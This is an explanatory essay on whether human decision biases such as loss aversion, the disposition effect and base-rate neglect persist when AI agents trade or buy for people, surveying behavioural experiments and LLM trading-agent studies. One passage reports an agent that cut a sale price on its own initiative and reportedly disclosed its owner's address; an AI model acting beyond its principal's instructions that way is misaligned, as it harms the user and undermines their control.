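# Whether human decision biases persist when AI agents choose for people

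## What it means for a bias to persist when an AI agent chooses

A decision bias is a systematic departure of choices or beliefs from a stated benchmark. "Systematic" means that the errors tend to go in the same direction, unlike those of someone who guesses too high one day and too low the next. Behavioural economists, who combine economics with the psychology of judgement, have documented many such departures since the 1970s, including a reluctance to accept losses and a tendency to misjudge probabilities. In most of that research, people chose for themselves. People can now delegate some of those choices to an AI agent, which is software, usually built around a language model, that makes decisions or takes actions for someone else. Whether their biases persist when they delegate is an open question, partly because "persist" can mean several things.

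### The two benchmarks

For choices, the benchmark is expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how much an outcome is worth to a person. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, with the products added up:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p their probabilities and u their utilities. A person who meets the benchmark picks the option with the highest total.

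Suppose a client bought a share for $90 and could sell it today for $80. If the company is sound, the share will be worth $100 in a year. If the company is in trouble, it will be worth $50. The client thinks the two equally likely. Let each dollar count, for simplicity, as one unit of utility. Holding the share is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, and selling it is worth 80, so the client should sell. A dislike of risk would only strengthen the case, since a sale brings a certain sum. The $90 that the client once paid appears nowhere in the calculation. (Tax can bring it back in, but where a realised loss lowers the tax bill, that is a reason to sell.)

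The benchmark for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Before the same company's latest results, the client put the chance of trouble at 20%. Suppose that 80% of troubled companies and 20% of sound ones publish poor results in a given quarter. The overall chance of poor results was then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, of which troubled companies account for 0.16. After the company publishes poor results, the chance of trouble is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 50%, the figure the client used above.

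A client who ignores the results and still puts the chance of trouble at 20% will value the share at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 and keep it. Given that belief, keeping it is correct, because holding is the better option whenever the chance of trouble is below 40%. A client may therefore hold because of a mistaken belief, or because of a biased choice despite an accurate belief.

Both benchmarks also need someone to specify what counts as part of the outcome. If booking a loss caused the client distress worth more than $5, and the calculation included that distress, holding would be the better choice. Researchers who call the refusal to sell a bias assume that only the money matters, or that the client would agree on reflection that only the money should matter.

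### Agents and the people they act for

The principal is the person for whom an agent makes a choice. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, use the word more broadly, for any person or business that deploys an agent. They distinguish between agents that carry out a whole task for the user (delegation) and agents that help the user decide better (assistance). The agent makes the choice only under delegation. They also give two motives for using an agent. People may want better decisions than they would reach with limited information or reasoning ability, or they may accept decisions of similar or lower quality to save a lot of effort. Only people with the first motive are counting on the agent to be less biased.

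A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that supplies the principal's instructions, the available options and the results of earlier steps, and that converts the model's replies into actions such as a search, a click or an order. This cycle repeats until the task is done. Ouyang and Sui (2026) built trading agents of this kind in *Dissecting AI Trading*. In each round, an agent receives a structured text with past prices, trading volumes, its own earlier trades and its current holdings. It writes its plans and observations into two files, which it receives again in the next round, then forecasts the price and submits its orders. The model receives the record of its own trades along with the current price, so it has the information to work out what it paid, whether or not that should affect its decisions.

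In late 2026, firms differ in how much they let agents do unsupervised. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on November 13, agents can pay merchants, but the user must pass a security check for every purchase. Since May, the American broker Robinhood (2026) has let customers connect an outside agent to a separate account, where it can trade shares without the customer's input on each order. Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents that try to log in to client accounts, according to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). There is little evidence on negotiation beyond anecdotes. One user of Meta's agent Muse said that it had arranged the sale of his keyboard on an online marketplace and had cut the price on its own initiative, according to PlayGround.ru's *ИИ-агент сам снизил цену товара, раскрыл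 адрес владельца*.

These rules affect bias because they determine when the principal can still step in. A person who must approve each purchase can refuse a good one for a bad reason. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within preset limits on spending, categories or periods. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that people should approve the instruction rather than each transaction, since an agent that needs a yes every time only speeds up checkout. The principal's biases could then affect a purchase only through the instruction, or through past behaviour that the agent can see. Many people may not delegate that much soon. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, describes European research in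 which consumers seemed comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money.

### Three questions under one word

The claim that a bias "persists" when an agent chooses can answer any of these questions:

- Does the model show the bias by itself? If it does so whoever it acts for, and even when it acts for nobody, this is the model's own bias.
- Does the principal's bias reach the agent's choices? If it does, through instructions or through past choices, this is a passed-on bias.
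- Does the principal end up with the outcome that a biased choice would have given?

Each question requires a different comparison. To find a model's own bias, a researcher removes the principal and observes how the model handles the problem alone. To find a passed-on bias, the researcher keeps the model fixed and changes the principal. To assess outcomes, the researcher compares the principal's final account with what the same person would have had after choosing alone. Answering yes to one question does not settle the others, as the example of the client with the $80 share can show.

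### The share that the client will not sell

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep shares that have lost it, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Terrance Odean studied the records of 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker and found that investors cashed in 14.8% of their available gains but only 9.8% of their available losses. According to a CFA Institute summary (1999), Odean treated the purchase price as the investors' reference point, the level from which people count outcomes as gains or losses. The concept of a reference point comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. If the client in the example counts from $90, selling at $80 is a certain loss, while holding leaves an even chance of coming out ahead. The client accepts that the company is as likely as not to be in trouble but still will not sell below $90.

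Now suppose the client hands the account to an agent and asks it to make as much money as possible. The agent may sell based on the current price and the company's prospects, without considering the purchase price, leaving the client with $80 in cash. In that case, the client's bias has not persisted in any sense. Rule-based software of the kind behind automated investment advisers can behave this way simply because nobody wrote the purchase price into its rules.

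The client might instead tell the agent never to sell at a loss, so the agent keeps a share that has fallen below its purchase price. The agent is doing its job by following a clear order, and the model may have no tendency of its own to favour the purchase price as a reference point. The bias is the client's, and it affects the decision through the instruction.

Suppose instead that the client adds nothing, and the agent still holds the share because the model treats $90 as a reference point. The agent would have done the same for a client without this bias. Its behaviour matches what this client would have done, but the match is a coincidence, or at most a sign that the model learned from text by people with similar habits.

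An agent that obeys the rule and an agent with its own reference point look identical from outside. Each account contains the same unsold share, and each client bears the same expected cost of $5. The outcome doesn't distinguish them either, because half the time the company proves sound, the share reaches $100, and holding looks wise in both accounts. The difference matters for the remedy, because a client can remove the rule by deleting a sentence, while a reference point inside a model affects everyone whose agent runs on that model. Most of those people will have no reason to suspect it.

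Robinhood promises that its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent then did. Such a review would show any rule the customer had given the agent, but not whether the model would have held the share without that rule.

That requires running the same model again without the rule. A fuller test varies the rule and the purchase price independently, while keeping the current price, the price history and the news about the company the same. If the client paid $60 instead of $90, a sale at $80 is a gain, so the rule no longer forbids it. The table shows the expected behaviour of three kinds of agent, all of which follow the rule when it applies.

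| Agent | No rule, bought at $90 | No rule, bought at $60 | "Never sell at a loss", bought at $90 | "Never sell at a loss", bought at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price no weight | Sells | Sells | Holds | Sells |
| Has the purchase price as its own reference point | Holds | Sells | Holds | Sells |
| Forecasts a recovery | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

With the rule in place, the agent that gives the purchase price no weight and the agent with its own reference point behave alike at either purchase price. They differ only when the rule is removed and the share is worth less than the client paid. The comparison with a $60 purchase is still necessary because of the agent in the last row, which puts the chance of trouble at 30%. That agent will hold whatever the client paid, and any fault lies in its forecast. Odean raised the same possibility about people, who may keep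 their losing shares because they expect them to do better soon. Asking the agent for its forecast before it trades provides a second check.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the researcher has to run each condition many times and measure how often the agent sells. An agent can also pick up a client's bias without any written rule, if it sees years of trades in which the client never sold a losing share and continues the pattern. To detect that, the researcher would swap in another client's trading history and keep the share and its purchase price the same. The purchase price may also not be the only reference point. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) looked at shares trading above their purchase price and compared models' orders when the price was still rising with their orders when it had dropped from its peak.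 After the drop, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B sold slightly less and bought more, as if the peak had become a second reference point, while Qwen-2.5 7B continued to take its gains.

Ouyang and Sui ran an experiment close to the half of the table without the rule. They put agents from fourteen language models into simulated markets for a single stock, told them to maximise their own earnings, and let them trade for twenty rounds. No agent was acting for anyone else, so any bias had to come from the model. Agents were more likely to be net sellers when the last price was above their average purchase price. This remained true after the researchers controlled for each agent's price forecasts, which is evidence against the idea that agents held losing shares just because they expected the price to recover.

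The way the experiment set purchase prices weakens the result. Each agent started with four shares it had not bought, and the researchers recorded their purchase price as 14 units, which was also the true value of a share given its dividends and the interest on cash. If an agent had bought no more shares, any price above the "purchase price" was also above what the share was worth, which is a sound reason to sell. Controlling for forecasts removes some of this problem but perhaps not all of it, since an agent can expect a high price to last a while and still prefer to sell now. The models included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3, all much less capable than those that people can connect to a brokerage account in late 2026.

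## What experiments on people show about choice under risk and uncertainty

The client who will not sell below $90 departs from expected utility by considering a past price. Experiments have revealed several other departures. Many use pairs of questions in which each answer looks sensible by itself, but no set of utilities can justify both. Economists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with a fair coin, and of uncertainty when the chooser does not, as with most investments.

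### The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known pair of choices in 1953. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. The sums are in millions of francs.

| Option | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A and then D. A makes them rich for certain, while the chances of winning in C and D are so close that the larger prize seems to matter more. In terms of expected utility, choosing A over B means that u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0). Taking 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves:

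0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

Choosing D over C, after taking 0.89 × u(0) from both sides, means the opposite:

0.11 × u(100) < 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

No utilities satisfy both lines. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of 100 million, and both options in the second include an 89% chance of nothing. This shared part should not affect the choice, but it does. Economists call this the common consequence effect.

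Professional investors also violate expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems in which the prizes depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. The second problem replaced the $25,000 outcome common to both options with zero, and 77% preferred the option with the $75,000 prize. Fifty-three percent of the managers gave this combination of answers, which expected utility rules out.

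The common ratio effect is a change in people's preferences when every chance of winning is divided by the same number. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical Israeli family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five took the certain sum. The same people then chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, which under expected utility theory cannot change which option a person prefers.

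Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox concerns uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities, rather than risk, where they do. One urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls. Another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when the prize is for red, and also when it is for green. Under the expected-utility benchmark, someone who prefers the first urn for red must think the chance of drawing red from the second is below 50%. Preferring the first urn for green likewise implies that the chance of drawing green from the second is below 50%. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so no belief about the second urn can explain both choices.

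People's tendency to avoid vague probabilities is usually called ambiguity aversion, but they do not always show it. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer betting on a subject they know well, where the probability is vague, to betting on a matched game of chance, where it is clear.

### The same outcomes as gains and as losses

In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky also posed two problems that differ only in wording. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then to choose between gaining another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining another 1,000. They asked a second group to imagine receiving 2,000, then to choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000.

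| Bonus | Choice | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gain 500 for certain | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | Even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing | 2,000 or 1,000 |
| 2,000 | Lose 500 for certain | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | Even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing | 1,000 or 2,000 |

Counting the bonus, both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the certain option, while in the second 69% took the gamble. People apparently ignored the bonus, since it came with either option, and considered only what would happen next. A change of choice when the same outcomes are described differently is called a framing effect. Expected utility theory can't account for it, because the theory's formula uses only outcomes and probabilities.

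### Prospect theory

Prospect theory changes the expected utility formula in two places. It replaces final outcomes with gains and losses from a reference point, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the value is:

V = w⁺(p) × v(gain) + w⁻(q) × v(loss)

Here p is the probability of the gain and q that of the loss. The value function v has one form for gains and another for losses:

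v(x) = x^α when x is a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β when x is a loss

With α and β below 1, each extra dollar counts for less the further the outcome is from the reference point. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2 and α equals β, losing $50 counts for twice as much as gaining $50.

The weighting function w turns probabilities into weights:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat lower, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For losses, the exponent is δ instead of γ. When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version of the theory calculates the weight of each prize by applying w to the chance of winning at least that amount, then subtracting w of the chance of winning more. The original version lacked this step and could rank a plainly worse gamble above a better one.

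Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers by having 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and certain sums over three sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.06, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 99% chance gets 0.91.

The students' answers also showed what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table gives the certain gain or loss that the median student considered equivalent to each gamble.

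| Gamble | Average result | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

In an experiment with 25 students, people sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the students. This pattern would explain why someone might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance.

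The same estimates reproduce the common ratio effect. The value of 4,000 is 1.288 times the value of 3,000, and an 80% chance has a weight of 0.607. The first gamble is therefore worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.78 times as much as the certain 3,000, so the formula ranks the certain sum higher. In the second problem, 4,000 scores 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.34 and 3,000 scores 0.29, so the formula ranks the larger prize higher. The estimates do less well on Allais's problem, where the prizes are in the millions. They give the last percentage point before certainty about ten times the weight of the step from 10% to 11%, which shifts the prediction in the right direction, but the formula still ranks B above A. This may be because the estimates were fitted to gambles of $400 or less.

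Loss aversion matters most when a gamble mixes gains and losses. Take an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. To isolate λ, let each dollar count equally and let the weights equal the probabilities:

With λ = 2.25: 0.5 × 110 − 2.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 55 − 112.5 = −57.5

With λ = 1: 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 55 − 50 = +5

A person with a λ of 2.25 refuses the gamble, and a person without loss aversion accepts it. The choice changes at a λ of 1.1. With the 1992 exponents and weights included, the totals are about −32.5 for the first person and +0.2 for the second, so they still choose differently, but the second person barely accepts.

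The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that ordinary risk aversion could not plausibly explain the refusal. Someone who maximised expected utility and turned down this gamble at every level of wealth would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars.

### How well the findings have held up

For a study published in 2020, researchers asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 original questions from 1979, adjusting only the currencies and sums. The pooled results matched the original ones for 16 of the 17 questions. Prospect theory makes its predictions about pairs of questions, and the results for 12 of the 13 pairs also replicated. The effects were mostly smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reversal of risk attitudes when gains become losses, which appeared much more reliably in some pairs than in others.

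Average results that match prospect theory do not show how many individuals fit it. *Replications will not help*, a response to the 2020 study, objects that the theory does not account for differences between people. This matters for delegation because an agent that assumed its principal had average loss aversion (λ) could misjudge someone who weighs gains as heavily as losses, or more heavily.

Estimates of λ have also come down a little. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported a median of 1.69, which was below the mean because a few very high values pulled the mean up. About 94%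 of the estimates were above 1. It also notes that economists still use 2.25 as a standard figure in financial models, though it came from those 25 students.

Two narrower reviews gave lower estimates of λ. One covered consumers' choices between brands and gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. The other fitted the same version of prospect theory to the raw data from every experiment it covered, all with mixed gambles, and got 1.31. Even a λ of 1.31 is enough to reject the $110 gamble in the simple calculation above, but an agent's advice on a gamble to win $150 or lose $100 would depend on which estimate it used.

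Lambda also depends on the other parts of the formula. For an even chance of losing $100, the students in the 1992 study required a median possible win of $202, a ratio of about 2. The full formula, with the median estimates for the same students, gives about $274. Researchers now estimate λ for language models as well, but comparing a model's λ with a human one reveals little if the two come from different formulas.

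Richard Thaler, who helped found behavioural economics, and Alex Imas re-examined the field's classic findings for their 2025 book *The Winner's Curse* and reran many of the experiments. In an article for Chicago Booth, where both teach, they report that loss aversion, the endowment effect and many other results are "robust to replication attempts." Thaler had a stake in the outcome because he first described many of these findings, but the two have put their instructions, data and code online for others to check. Imas told Graci in an interview about the book that the biggest change in the field has been the move from the laboratory to real settings. Evidence from real settings matters here because the decisions people hand to agents have real consequences, and most of the evidence so far in this section comes from hypothetical questions.

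### The endowment effect

People often ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In an experiment reported in 1990, Kahneman, Thaler and the economist Jack Knetsch gave coffee mugs to half of 44 students and let them trade with the other half. The mugs sold for $6 in the university shop. Since chance decided who got one, about half of the 22 mugs should have gone to new owners. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The median owner wanted about $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75.

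Loss aversion could explain the gap. The owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, and the buyer counts getting one as a gain, so a λ of about 2 would produce a gap of about this size. Unlike the gambles, the experiment involves no risk, which suggests that loss aversion also affects choices with certain outcomes.

Critics questioned whether ownership caused the gap between buying and selling prices. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that participants in earlier experiments may have misunderstood an unfamiliar way of stating prices, or treated it like haggling, where sellers start high and buyers start low. When they trained participants in the method, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used the same procedures and also found no reliable gap for mugs, but they found one for lottery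 tickets.

Experience may also matter. John List found in 2003 that ordinary visitors to a sports memorabilia fair were reluctant to swap an item they had just received for another of similar value, but experienced dealers were not. In laboratory samples, roughly a quarter of people behave as if gains weighed more than losses, so a group's average can hide people with the opposite tendency. Thaler and Imas are right that the original effect can be reproduced, but its cause is disputed. An owner may not want an agent to copy a bias that disappears with practice at trading.

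### Tastes or errors

Researchers who study gambles also dispute whether the patterns in people's choices are tastes or errors, and the answer affects what to expect from an agent. If loss aversion is a taste, like a dislike of flying, a faithful agent should respect it, even if it costs the principal money. Software would have no such taste unless it had learned it from people or been told about it. But if the patterns are errors that people make because weighing up a gamble is hard, an agent that does the sums correctly should avoid them, and its principal should be pleased. An agent that also has difficulty processing numbers might make similar errors for similar reasons.

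Prospect theory only describes choices, so it is compatible with either view, but many economists read its parameters as tastes. Thaler and Imas list loss aversion among biases in preferences, according to *Behavioral Economics Anomalies* (2025), Markus' Academy's notes on a talk they gave.

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed an account based on error in 2021. In their model, the mind registers sums of money imprecisely, much as the eye judges lengths, and then corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the sums it usually meets. The correction is sensible and follows Bayes' rule, but it makes large sums seem closer to small ones than they are. Suppose someone can have a certain sum C or a chance p of winning X. A person who simply wants the most money on average should gamble when X ÷ C is greater than 1/p. In the model, the typical switching point is higher:

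X ÷ C = (1/p)^(1/b)

Here b is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as perception becomes less precise. With an even chance of winning and a b of 0.8, the prize must be 2.38 times the certain sum, rather than twice, for the person to favor the gamble. This person looks averse to risk but has no preference for safety. The model also correctly predicts that the same person will sometimes give different answers to the same question.

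In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how sure they were that their own valuation of a gamble was right. The less sure people were, the more their answers resembled probability weighting. Enke and Graeber suggest that unsure people pull their answers towards a middling default. For example, someone who gives 70% of the weight to the stated probability and 30% to a default of 50% would treat a 5% chance as 18.5% and a 95% chance as 81.5%. When the researchers made the problems harder to understand, people's answers moved closer to the middle, which a fixed preference about risk would not explain.

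### Gambles without the risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea tried to separate risk preferences from error by removing the risk. Participants put a value on sets of 100 boxes with money in them. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other 10. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid out what was inside. Under the "mirror" rule, it added up the money in all the boxes and divided by 100, so the set paid exactly $22.50 and no attitude to risk could justify valuing it at any other amount.

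Participants valued lotteries and mirrors in much the same way. They overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued mirrors of likely ones, and did the reverse for losses. By Oprea's measure, this fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

Oprea found that loss aversion was 80% as strong when each gamble was replaced by a "mirror" that paid the gamble's average value for certain. In the gambles, people chose between nothing for certain and an even chance of losing $10 or winning a larger sum, which rose down a list. When the prize was $16, the mirror paid a certain $3. Turning it down meant giving up $3 with no risk of loss, yet many participants turned down offers of this kind.

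In the main experiment, 184 participants recruited online each valued both lotteries and mirrors. Those who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries tended to show them strongly in mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the patterns came purely from a taste for or against risk. Oprea concluded that the patterns come in large part from the difficulty of valuing anything made up of many parts.

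Four critics, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu, reanalyzed his data and attributed his results to confusion among participants. Simonsohn set out their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. He reported that 75% of participants had got at least one of eight simple questions about the payment rules wrong. Among the other 25%, the median person valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. The valuations also showed confusion, since 21% of participants valued a small chance of $25 more than a large one or made a similar mistake, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

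Careless answers can resemble the choices prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks at random from a list of values between $0 and $25 will choose about $12.50 on average. That far overvalues a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and far undervalues a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. Wu (2025) adds in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* that carelessness can also produce the correlation between how people value lotteries and mirrors, since a careless person is careless with both. Sohn (2025) tested Oprea's method separately and reported in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* that 55% of participants put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 such boxes. Participants who avoided that mistake valued mirrors much more accurately.

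Oprea replied that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that mistakes became much rarer as participants worked through them. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) also showed that the critics' result depends on using the median. Even among participants who made no mistakes, the average valuation of mirrors differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, about three-quarters of individual deviations were in that direction, and the correlation remained. In a shorter response to the blog post, Oprea said he was not rejecting prospect theory as a description of what people do.

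The reply weakens the claim that the effect disappears when people understand the task, but it does not rule out carelessness as an explanation. When the correct value is near one end of a list, almost every careless answer errs in the direction prospect theory predicts, so a few careless people can move the average. According to Data Colada, 12.4% of participants who made no mistakes on the questions still gave incoherent valuations.

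Choices between two options are a better test, because random answers move the results towards an even split and so cannot by themselves produce the opposite majorities of 80% and 65% in the common ratio problems. The evidence from mirrors in this format is mixed. In an experiment by Wu, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical.

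The critics have the stronger case on the mirror experiment, because so many participants gave incoherent answers. Their criticism does not undermine Enke and Graeber's finding that people show more probability weighting on harder problems, and Oprea and Simonsohn agree that earlier researchers paid too little attention to careless answers. Some of what economists have measured as taste is therefore probably error, though nobody has established how much. Researchers could use mirrors to help find out where a language model's bias comes from. If a model values the mirror at $22.50 but the matching lottery at $18, poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the difference.

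## What experiments on people show about learning and about representing options

Experiments with gambles usually state the outcomes and often the probabilities. Someone buying a share or a jacket also has to form beliefs from news and past experience, and decide which features of the options to compare. People make systematic errors in both tasks. Many common explanations involve limited attention, memory or effort. AI agents may not share these limits, so when they choose for people, the cause of an error matters as well as its size.

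### Base-rate neglect

For the client with the $80 share, poor results raised the chance of trouble from 20% to 50%. The calculation is simpler in odds. The prior odds of trouble were 1 to 4, and poor results are four times as likely from a troubled company as from a healthy one, so multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 1.

A client who considers only the results may reason that 80% of troubled companies publish results like these, so trouble is now 80% likely. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, because the client ignores how common trouble was before the results came out. The client would then value the share at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = $60 and might accept $65 for it, although holding it is worth $75.

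Kahneman and Tversky found the error with a problem about a taxi. In a city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident says the taxi involved was blue, and tests show the witness gets colours right 80% of the time. The chance that the taxi was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%. People typically answered 80%.

To measure the error, researchers give each part of Bayes' rule a weight:

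ln(posterior odds) = a × ln(prior odds) + b × ln(likelihood ratio)

Under Bayes' rule, a and b are both 1. An answer of 80% to the taxi problem means that a is 0. In experiments with decks of cards, however, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) estimated a at 0.98, which is almost no neglect of the base rate. Participants in those experiments worked only with numbers, with no witness testimony. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved such problems when the figures were percentages, and about 24% when they were counts, such as 8 people out of 1,000. Both comparisons suggest that people have trouble picking out and combining the relevant numbers. A program that applies Bayes' rule avoids this problem if someone gives it the base rate.

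### Weak and strong signals

The card experiments were mainly about b, the weight on new evidence. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in mirrored proportions. If spades make up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck, drawing a spade means there is a 60% chance that the deck is green. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people such problems, in which the more common suit made up between just over 50% and about 95% of each deck.

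They defined the strength of a signal, S, as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the correct answer. On average, people responded as if the strength were:

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, a card that should move someone from 50% to 52% moves them to about 53%, and one that should move them to 90% moves them only to about 83%. People switch from overreacting to underreacting at a p of 64%. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Earlier researchers had concluded that people mostly underreact, but none of the 21 papers with similar designs in a survey had tested a single signal with a p below 60%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), participants who could pay for cards bought too many weak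 signals and too few strong ones.

The pattern also appears outside card puzzles. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chance of winning overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. For betting and options markets, where nobody knows the correct probability, Augenblick and colleagues used the property of Bayes' rule that, on average, beliefs should move only as much as uncertainty falls. They measured movement by adding up squared changes in the probability implied by prices. Prices for options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when expiry was months away, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so the market results are weaker evidence about beliefs than the experimental results.

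The usual explanation, which resembles the imprecision Khaw, Li and Woodford proposed for gambles, is that people know which way the news points but only roughly how strong it is, so they shade their estimate towards the middle. People with less practice or lower scores on a short reasoning test showed more of the bias, as this account predicts. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, add limited attention and argue that people first simplify a problem around whatever stands out. Software that can count cards should get the deck problems right, but in markets and basketball games the strength of news is uncertain for everyone, and an agent with a noisy estimate would have good reason to shade it in the same way.

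### Forecasts that follow the latest value

People tend to make opposite errors when they infer a hidden state, such as which deck a card came from, and when they forecast the next value of something, such as sales or a price. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that surveys of forecasts mostly show overreaction, while experiments on inference mostly show underreaction. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants given the same information underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they forecast the outcome.

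The most detailed evidence on forecasting comes from Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*. Their participants watched a series of numbers that followed this rule:

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + noise

The number ρ (rho) measures persistence. When ρ is 1, each value starts from the last one, so a rise is permanent apart from later noise, and when ρ is 0, the last value has no bearing on the next. In the main experiment, 207 people recruited online each saw 40 past values from a series with one of six levels of persistence. They then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing one new value each round, and earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers measured how much the forecasts rose with the latest value and used this to work out the level of persistence that would justify them.

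| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence implied by forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

When persistence and the long-run average are both 0, the best forecast is always 0, but the average participant forecast about 18 after a value of 40. Participants overreacted most when persistence was low, and they overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

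Afrouzi and colleagues attribute this to the effort of recalling and averaging older values. The latest value is already in mind, so people rely on it when they judge what is normal. In support of this explanation, overreaction fell when the researchers drew a red line on the screen at the long-run average, and also when they made participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. Telling MIT students the general form of the rule, without its numbers, made no difference.

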